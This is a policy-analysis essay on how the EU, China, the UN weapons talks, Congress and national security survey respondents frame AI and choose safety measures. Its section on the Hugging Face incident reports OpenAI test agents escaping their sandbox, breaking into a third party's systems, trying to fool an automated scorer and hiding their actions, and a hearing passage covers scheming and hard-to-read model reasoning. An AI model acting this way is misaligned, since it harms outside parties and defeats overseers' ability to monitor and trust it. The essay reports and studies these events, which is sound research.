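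The delay resembles what the race argument would predict, since European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China. There was also an ordinary administrative reason for it. The bodies writing the standards were late, and companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what the inspectors would accept. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to suspend them. If fear of losing the race had been the main motive, those would have been the obvious rules to relax, because they apply to the developers at the frontier. (Few of these developers are European, though, which makes the rules cheaper for Europe to keep.)

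### Registration and emergency planning in China

In August 2025 China's State Council published its guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The State Council aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it treats AI as a general technology whose value comes from wide use, but it expects AI to spread much faster than they do. It also calls for systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and mentions the dangers of opaque models, false output and discrimination.

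China already had a compulsory check before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator has registered hundreds of services. Baidu waited six months for an assessment of this kind.

That assessment covers very different content from what American or British safety researchers would choose. A February 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Companies that develop a model without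 offering it to the Chinese public are exempt, so a laboratory could run an untested model internally.

China is still strong evidence that a government in a technological race can require checks before release. The State Council wants AI used everywhere, but it accepts a delay for each new chatbot because it worries about political instability at least as much as losing time. Guo and Zhang's study of Chinese policy texts points to the same priority.

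Translation complicates any comparison because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to choose between them each time. A Chinese official using this word could not have made Kyle's change from "safety" to "security".

Chinese leaders have widened the range of AI risks they plan for. In February 2025 the government included AI in its revised national emergency response plan. In October the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A new article promises state support for AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and stronger supervision. The legislators evidently saw no conflict between promoting a national asset and supervising it. But the article is general, and its effect depends on the rules that regulators write. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI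 law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

China describes AI differently abroad. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a potential international public good and calls for open-source cooperation, shared infrastructure and common methods of assessing risk. At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. The Chinese government may believe that AI should be shared, but it would also benefit if other countries accepted that view, because China cannot freely buy American chips.

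### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Strategies for civilian AI contain so many frames that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which have run for more than a decade, are a simpler case because all the governments involved treat the systems as weapons. If that frame led to particular measures, the governments might be expected to agree on some.

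Talks on autonomous weapons have produced very little agreement. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 the members gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

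Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Most governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia replied that existing law already covers these weapons, and it had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

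The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning on the last night of talks, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The Associated Press also reported a softened agreement in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), and wrote that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons.

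The United States and Russia had already weakened an expert text in September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post, they forced the removal of a requirement that people review the targets an AI system selects. A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), says they also removed requirements that the systems behave predictably and reliably. Each sent about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

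The deleted safeguards resembled parts of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so American diplomats may have objected less to the safeguards than to being bound by other countries, as the Pentagon had objected to being bound by Anthropic. But the Pentagon was also rewriting the directive and had not published the new version by late September, so it may have been planning to loosen its own safeguards.

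The usual race argument does not work well against a treaty, because a treaty would bind the rival too. A government can still object that the rival would cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may be enough to remove the need for human approval from a drone. However, the American and Russian arguments in these reports were mainly about the form of the rules and whether existing law is adequate, not about verification.

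China takes a position between the two camps. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, it supported restricting fully autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn beyond what people expect. China would give up little under such a ban, because hardly any army would want a weapon like that.

All of these governments use the weapon frame, so it cannot explain why they disagree. Their military positions explain more of the disagreement. States with advanced programmes would give up more under a treaty, while a country with no such programme would give up little and gain some protection. Humanitarian conviction also matters, and JURIST reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

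### Four governments compared

The table includes the American position for comparison. The last column lists measures that a government has opposed, postponed or not adopted.

| Government | Dominant frame | Measure accepted | Measure resisted, postponed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrastructure; weapon in defence | Voluntary access for testing | Compulsory licences; binding rules on autonomous weapons |
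| United Kingdom | Infrastructure, with the agent frame growing since 2025 | Voluntary testing; government research on control | Power to halt a release (missing) |
| European Union | Tool, regulated as a product | Compulsory duties for high-risk uses and powerful models | High-risk rules on the original timetable (postponed) |
| China | Infrastructure | Security assessment and registration before public release | Comprehensive AI law (left off the 2025 plan) |

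All four want to own or lead in AI, and they differ most on whether to make safety checks compulsory. Treating AI as a national asset therefore does not by itself rule out compulsory checks, though it could make them less likely. Four cases are too few to measure any such effect.

The governments also differ in many other ways that could explain their safety decisions. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, while Britain and the European Union mainly regulate foreign developers or try to attract them. The European Commission has no army and leaves national security to the member states, which may be why it rarely talks about AI as a weapon. In China, the State Council can issue a guideline that officials across the country must follow, and companies have little chance of overturning a regulator's decision in court. An American company can sue, as Anthropic did. A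 British minister who wants new powers has to wait for Parliament to pass a bill. "Registration" and "testing" also mean different things in these systems. For example, a Chinese regulator tests a chatbot's political answers, while British researchers test whether a model can copy itself.

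## What members of Congress say in public

Members of Congress describe AI most openly in committee hearings, where transcripts record each speaker's exact words. In a few minutes, a member may say what AI is, who is to blame for its dangers and which measures to adopt or reject. Readers can therefore learn more about one person's reasoning from a transcript than from a strategy that three officials signed.

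The setting of a hearing also affects what members say. Committees choose their witnesses, so a chair who worries about China can invite people who share that worry. Members know that voters, donors and party leaders may watch. Some discussion also happens in private. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders planned a closed, bipartisan session for 16 September 2026, with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Hearings are therefore much better evidence of what members will defend in public than of what they believe.

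### Three beliefs in the Senate's oversight hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The 15 hours of recordings cover subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes.

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as industry, academia or the media. She then grouped passages of testimony by theme. Each passage was a single statement of one to six lines, usually about three, because she was looking for broad ideas more than patterns of wording. As she coded, she wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up. She found three that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up.

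One belief was that AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. In Leach's view, this belief makes present harms, such as automated scams, seem worth accepting for the sake of the benefits.

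She takes the idea partly from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote about a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Tomato workers lost an estimated 32,000 jobs as the machine spread. Many people saw machines as neutral tools, so they dismissed the workers' complaints as opposition to progress.

But someone can expect huge benefits from AI and still want strict rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

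The second belief, that AI is inevitable, was a direct argument against a pause. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." But he also compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, which is a reason for more enforcement. Although he believed nobody could stop AI, which ruled out a pause, by September 2026 he was urging colleagues to support a bill for federal testing of advanced AI.

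Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. It resembles the national-asset claim, and witnesses used it to argue against several kinds of rules. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned against copying China's "state-driven" approach, which he contrasted with America's market-driven one. Altman did not want new laws to stop innovation by small companies and open-source developers. Dally wanted to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", a mild form of the race argument.

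Leach also puts IBM's Christina Montgomery in this group. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. This is the tool frame. In the passages Leach quotes, Montgomery mentions neither the United States nor China.

Leach is a critic of the industry, as her word "misunderstandings" suggests. She looked for industry-dominated accounts of the public interest, so her method was likely to find them. She coded the testimony without a second reader to check her judgements, and she does not count how often each belief appeared or how often anyone challenged it.

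The paper also counts its witnesses inconsistently. Leach writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, but she later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". She labels eight of the 21 as tech industry and describes another five as partly or formerly connected to it, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of those five count as its representatives.

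Leach's evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is mixed. Altman made claims about cancer before Senator Blumenthal did. But by Leach's labels, Senator Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third.

Leach also holds that AI models only copy and predict, and that they will never live up to the industry's promises. Later evidence counts against this view. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, points out that an unreleased OpenAI model has since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Blumenthal claimed more in 2023 than the evidence then supported, but large benefits were plausible.

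Leach's study shows that talk of American values, innovation and Chinese competition was common among Democrats before Donald Trump returned to office. Every senator she quotes is a Democrat, so the study provides little evidence about Republicans.

### Did the public influence Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied who influenced whom, using about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used text analysis to find three frames, which are more about why AI matters than what it is. The innovation frame is about economic growth, the competition frame is about losing to China, and the ethics frame covers matters such as bias, rights and safety.

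His counts give these shares:

| Frame | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are hard to compare with the others because an article has room for several frames and a tweet usually does not. In their tweets, members of Congress mentioned ethics about as often as the economy and more than twice as often as competition.

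Schiff then used statistical models to test whether a rise in one group's attention to AI predicted a later rise in another's. Public discussion of AI in general and of its economic side predicted later attention in Congress, but public discussion of ethical concerns and of competition with China did not. Members therefore probably did not pick up the race argument from the public on Twitter.

Schiff warns that his methods can show little about causes. Voters and politicians may both be reacting to the same news, with voters reacting faster. His data also end almost three years before ChatGPT was released, at a time when few voters had knowingly used a chatbot. The 187 congressional tweets about competition are a small sample for three years.

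### "We can't slow down"

In March 2025, a Senate Armed Services hearing on AI in cyber operations took competition with China as its starting point. The official record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists only two senators as present, the Republican chair, Mike Rounds, and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen. They had just come from a closed session with Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices, so the public heard only part of the discussion.

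Rounds mostly spoke of AI as a weapon. He wanted "offensive, and defensive cyber tools" and companies that move "at breakneck speed". He also spoke of it as a race, telling the witnesses that "we can't slow down" because competitors would pull ahead. In the same question, he asked how the country could keep going without losing sight of the dangers.

Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the military, had just described five problems that artificial general intelligence could cause:

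- It might give its first owner a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back.
- It might shift the balance of power towards the countries that adopt it best.
- It might become a "malicious mentor" that teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
- It might escape human control and become an independent actor in the world.
- The race to build it might itself start a conflict.

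Mitre's list combines the weapon, tool and agent frames, and he saw no need to choose between them. He agreed with Rounds that the United States should stay at the forefront. He advised the government to follow the technology closely, look for military uses and prepare for emergencies, including a loss of control. When Rosen asked about guardrails, he recommended testing what models can do and left regulation to the government. His example shows that someone can take the agent frame seriously and still recommend only tests and contingency plans.

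Rosen wanted both tests and limits. She compared benchmarks to school tests that show whether a child is learning. David Ferris, of the AI company Cohere, suggested leaning towards agility without giving up security or reliability. Rosen replied that lives were at stake and that AI was "still a computer just analyzing data". Her view of AI as a tool supported a safety measure, because she thought a mere computer should not make the final decision.

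Rounds raised the same issue, citing the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had identified and attacked targets without a person's approval. He asked the witnesses whether a human should make each decision, supervise a system after arming it, or stay out of it entirely. Dan Tadross of Scale AI answered that the choice depends on the use, because human approval takes time and missile defence may allow less than a minute to respond. Both men treated human approval as an engineering trade-off rather than an absolute requirement.

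Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to governments. Tadross told the senators that China led in data and had spent at least $1.2 billion labelling it in the past year, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. He recommended that the Pentagon invest in data infrastructure. His figures may be right, but his employer, Scale AI, sells that kind of service.

### Models that refuse to kill

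In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members of both parties voicing their fears. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that AI systems could stop American forces from taking lethal action because a model had concluded it was not moral.

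This is the agent frame, since McGuire imagined a model that acts on its own judgement against its user's wishes. But what he feared was too much restraint. An official with this fear might want a model with fewer moral limits, which is close to what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic two months earlier. Many safety researchers would want a model to refuse some orders. The agent frame therefore does not lead to one particular set of measures, because officials may disagree about what they want an agent to do. (The account does not say which remedy McGuire preferred.)

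Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI "is not going anywhere" but asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place, and he imagined the house on fire in ten years. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared an automated factory to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

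Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, used the race argument to support action by Congress rather than oppose it. He warned that the country could lose its edge in AI if Congress failed to act on national security concerns.

A House hearing on 4 June kept closer to the infrastructure frame. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, a security start-up and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The law firm Pillsbury had the impression that policymakers were increasingly interested in practical questions, such as where models come from, which systems they can reach and how companies repair the flaws that AI finds. These are questions about protecting networks. The following month, an accident prompted members to ask about the agents themselves.

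### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity exam that may have included unsolvable problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents ran without the kind of safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

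METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 took part in the attack.

The investigators concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the exam answers by cheating, so they weren't looking for those. Most wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting the answers. They also tried to hide what they had done.

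OpenAI took more than a week to discover its role in the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

The agents had coordinated with one another, concealed their actions and harmed a third party, all of which fits the agent frame. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended, although its report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. But an official could also blame OpenAI's poor monitoring, much as Narayan had pointed to weak security when describing that summer's incidents to the British Parliament.

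METR's figures are also limited, because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) complained that METR got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

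### Hawley's case for liability

Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" in a 10 September inquiry into the incident. On 30 September he chaired *Rogue AI* (2026), a subcommittee hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Altman declined to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

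The title "Rogue AI" belongs to the agent frame, but Hawley based his legal argument on AI agents being "a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. He summed this up as "if you break it, you pay for it" and saw it as ordinary American law.

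Calling the agents products denies their makers the excuse that an agent "went rogue" and nobody was to blame. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports Hawley's complaint that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it. Hawley also rejected their request for an exemption from antitrust law and did not want them to write their own regulations.

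Hawley therefore described what had happened in terms of the agent frame but proposed a remedy from the tool frame. He didn't have to decide how dangerous AI will become, and he told the hearing he wasn't sure it would lead to human extinction. The bill he had announced the day before would also make users liable if they deployed an agent recklessly.

Hawley's position went against his party's interests as its leaders saw them. The day before the hearing, Trump and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met AI executives, and the White House announced its voluntary safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Party loyalty therefore cannot explain Hawley's position, which makes it more plausible that he was sincere. But his view might be more about the companies than about AI, since someone who distrusts large technology firms would want to hold them liable whatever their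 product.

### What the witnesses proposed

None of the five witnesses represented an AI developer, a large change from the earlier oversight hearings. Two, Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, led organisations that test AI models. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Hawley had wanted Altman there too.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. He said the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests and conceal the cheating.

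Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies "scheming", where a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. He also wanted companies to monitor their models and preserve a readable record of the models' reasoning. A test just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was still an internal prototype.

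Hobbhahn also said that such records were already becoming harder to read. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not clearly understand, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a non-English form that they could not fully follow. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution.

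Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminal hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when no person meant to break in. He recommended strict liability for serious harms such as injury and death, so that a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, whereas Hawley's bill would cover reckless design. The difference matters most in the cases that worry people who use the agent frame, where an agent does something its developer could not have foreseen. A court may find that the developer was not reckless, and the victim might get nothing under Hawley's bill.

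Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, mostly used the tool and infrastructure frames. He described an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In his view, AI makes attacks faster and easier but does not necessarily create new kinds of attack. He asked for better sharing of threat information and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.

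Kokotajlo came closest to asking for a slowdown. He expected AI companies to automate their own research, possibly by the end of 2028, and then to run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how they divide their computing power. He also proposed that they cut the share of computing power they use for AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10%, and put the rest into safety research and useful products.

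### Slowing down and China

The senators' positions show how loosely their worries about AI were tied to the measures they wanted:

| Senator | Stated concern | Measure favoured or raised | Measure or argument rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) | Reckless companies and their products | Liability and criminal penalties | Antitrust exemption; rules written by the companies |
| Ernst (Republican) | Falling behind China; fears about the technology | Continued development with stronger safeguards | A pause |
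| Scott (Republican) | The Chinese Communist Party | Staying competitive | None reported |
| Moody (Republican) | Fraud and harm to children | Transparency and incident reporting | None reported |
| Peters (Democrat) | Danger both in slowing down and in carrying on | None reported | Slowing down alone (doubted) |
| Kim (Democrat) | Incidents that nobody reports | Rules that go beyond voluntary commitments | Reliance on companies' promises |
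| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Loss of control and hostile use | Federal testing | None reported |
| Gallego (Democrat) | Agents that people cannot monitor | None reported | The claim that China would leave agents unrestricted |

Party explains part of this pattern. Roll Call observed that most Republicans stayed close to Trump's position on China, while Democrats focused on mandatory standards. Hawley and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, were exceptions.

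Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because American companies could fall behind if the United States slowed AI development and China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was more certain about how China would respond, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

If China agreed to similar limits, Peters's objection would largely disappear. Such a deal is less likely if Ernst's prediction is right. But Ernst objected to a pause, and her objection is much weaker against incident reporting or preserving a model's reasoning, since neither requires a company to stop training.

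Gallego questioned whether China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue AI agents operate freely in its controlled economy and society. China's compulsory checks on public chatbots partly support his argument.

However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, which those checks would not cover. Gallego and Ernst could also both be right, because the Chinese government might strictly control agents and still keep training more capable ones.

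No senator in the accounts by Liu, LaCasse and Roll Call disputes that OpenAI's agents acted outside human direction, and none calls for a pause. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage, Blumenthal wanted the government to test models, and Ernst wanted to keep developing them with better safeguards. Whether each senator favored slowing down depended on what they expected China to do as well as on whether they saw AI as an agent.

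According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo answered the race argument by saying that slowing the leading American companies could also slow China's progress at the frontier, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than Peters and Ernst feared. But their objection still holds if Chinese companies can make the same advances without learning from American models.

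## What officials say when asked

Officials who fill in a confidential questionnaire have less reason to perform for an audience than members of Congress at a public hearing, so their answers may be closer to what they believe. But they usually have to choose among options a researcher wrote, which may not match how they think about AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners in September 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to more than 70 questions about AI's risks, its military uses and the policies they would support.

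### Who answered the national security survey

IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. Each was offered $150. Of the 111, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon and 36% at the State Department, but only 17% had worked in or for Congress, so the results are a poor guide to what legislators think.

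The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. The institute also publishes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Recruitment is a bigger worry, because people willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this. In the foreword, though, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction, but a larger sample from the same networks would have had the same bias.

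IST ran its survey from 30 April to 15 July 2026. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili's observation that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. It closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so respondents answered before that summer's incidents became public.

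### Misuse and loss of control

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to American national security. Misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI were each in the top three for 39%.

The leading answer fits the weapon frame. Ceding agency is closer to the agent frame, but it can happen with a system that has no goals of its own. A commander who stops checking a model's recommendations has ceded agency to it, even if the model is just a bad tool. One respondent worried about not knowing which tasks people had handed to AI and which of their skills had weakened as a result.

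To find out whether these views affect policy, a researcher could check whether the people who worried about ceding agency preferred different safety measures from those who worried about misuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mostly describe the answers to one question at a time, so they do not make this comparison. But IST has the data and has invited other researchers to analyse it.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, misreports the median as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili was also wrong to say at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, since half of them put the chance at a third or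 less.

Their estimates for a catastrophe were much lower, with only 26% seeing at least a 10% chance that AI would cause one killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many of them must therefore think that people could lose control of an AI system without mass deaths, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period. An official with this view might treat loss of control as a serious accident and fund detection and recovery, while one who expected mass deaths would have more reason to support a pause.

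Recovery may be difficult, however. In an optional section on cybersecurity, IST asked 42 respondents whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. Nobody was highly confident that they could, and almost half said it would depend entirely on how the operators had set up the system.

### How much risk is leadership worth?

IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

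Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk. Among the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. IST combines the two groups and reports that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept.

This striking result represents only about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample, though the press release calls them "a majority of national security experts". The 16% are also ambiguous, since someone whose two answers fall in the same range may think the risk is slightly below the limit.

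Some of the 61% may not favour slowing down, because a respondent could think the risk is too high and still accept the race argument. Comparing risk with limit cannot show how many hold both views.

### Red lines

Respondents also chose the red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
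| AI may not control nuclear command and communications by itself | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No use of AI for mass surveillance | 52% |

Almost all of the practitioners supported the rule on nuclear launch, a limit Biden had already set. The two least popular red lines cover the uses Anthropic refused to support in its dispute with the Pentagon, but each still had a majority, so there was considerable sympathy for Anthropic's position. Support for a ban on mass surveillance might have been higher if IST had asked about civil liberties, since surveillance has no obvious connection with escalation.

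The nuclear answers also show that a strict ban does not depend on the agent frame. IST put further questions to 42 respondents, mostly experts on defence or on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Asked about the greatest risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included people trusting the machine too readily under time pressure. In their written answers, respondents were more afraid of an accidental launch than a deliberate one. These fears are about an unreliable tool and the people using it, and they can justify a complete ban if the tool is unreliable enough and the stakes are high enough.

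### Speed and safety

In its policy outlook chapter, IST reports how respondents would balance the speed of AI development against safety. The most common answer was "balanced", at 38%. Another 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it.

IST describes the result as slightly skewed towards caution, but the difference of three percentage points is only about three people. A stronger sign of caution is that 12% strongly prioritised safety, while only 2% strongly prioritised speed.

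Respondents' answers about which kind of AI the country should prioritise give a better idea of what caution would mean in practice. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which was the least popular combination and the one leading AI companies are trying to build. General-purpose systems with little autonomy and highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose each got 28%. An official can evidently want American leadership in AI without wanting the country to be first to build a general-purpose agent.

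Respondents considered testing and evaluation the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. The report gives the share who rated it highly effective or nearly so as 79% in one place and 74% in another. International coordination came last, at 44% in the report's summary of the chapter. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Several people who gave a qualified answer doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements. People may support negotiations in principle but expect little from them, which is one reason support in a survey may not turn into pressure on a government.

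### "A tool to acquire"

In the survey's most direct comment on framing, one respondent wrote that officials treat AI as "a tool to acquire" when it is really "a strategic environment" that changes deterrence, escalation and the time available for decisions. The respondent was answering a question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present this as a finding under the heading "Experts urge a conceptual shift", but they attribute it to "some responses", quote one person and do not say how many others agreed. They used a language model to help identify themes in the written answers, and team members then read the full text to check and refine the analysis. The comment illustrates one official's thinking, but it does not show that the community as a whole rejects the tool frame.

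Calling AI an environment doesn't clearly point to one policy either. The idea is that officials have to deal with an environment, whereas they can decline to buy a tool. That could support arms control, because one country's choices affect everyone, or faster military reform. Reiner and Shanahan mainly use it to argue for reorganising the armed forces around "a new logic of competition" and redesigning how they fight. They also ask for much more testing elsewhere in the foreword.

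Respondents complained most often that the government underestimates how quickly AI is advancing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many also said that officials lack the technical knowledge to judge AI and so depend on companies for information. This dependence might explain where some mental models come from. The vendor's interests can influence how an official who learns about AI from a vendor understands it, long before anyone lobbies for a particular bill.

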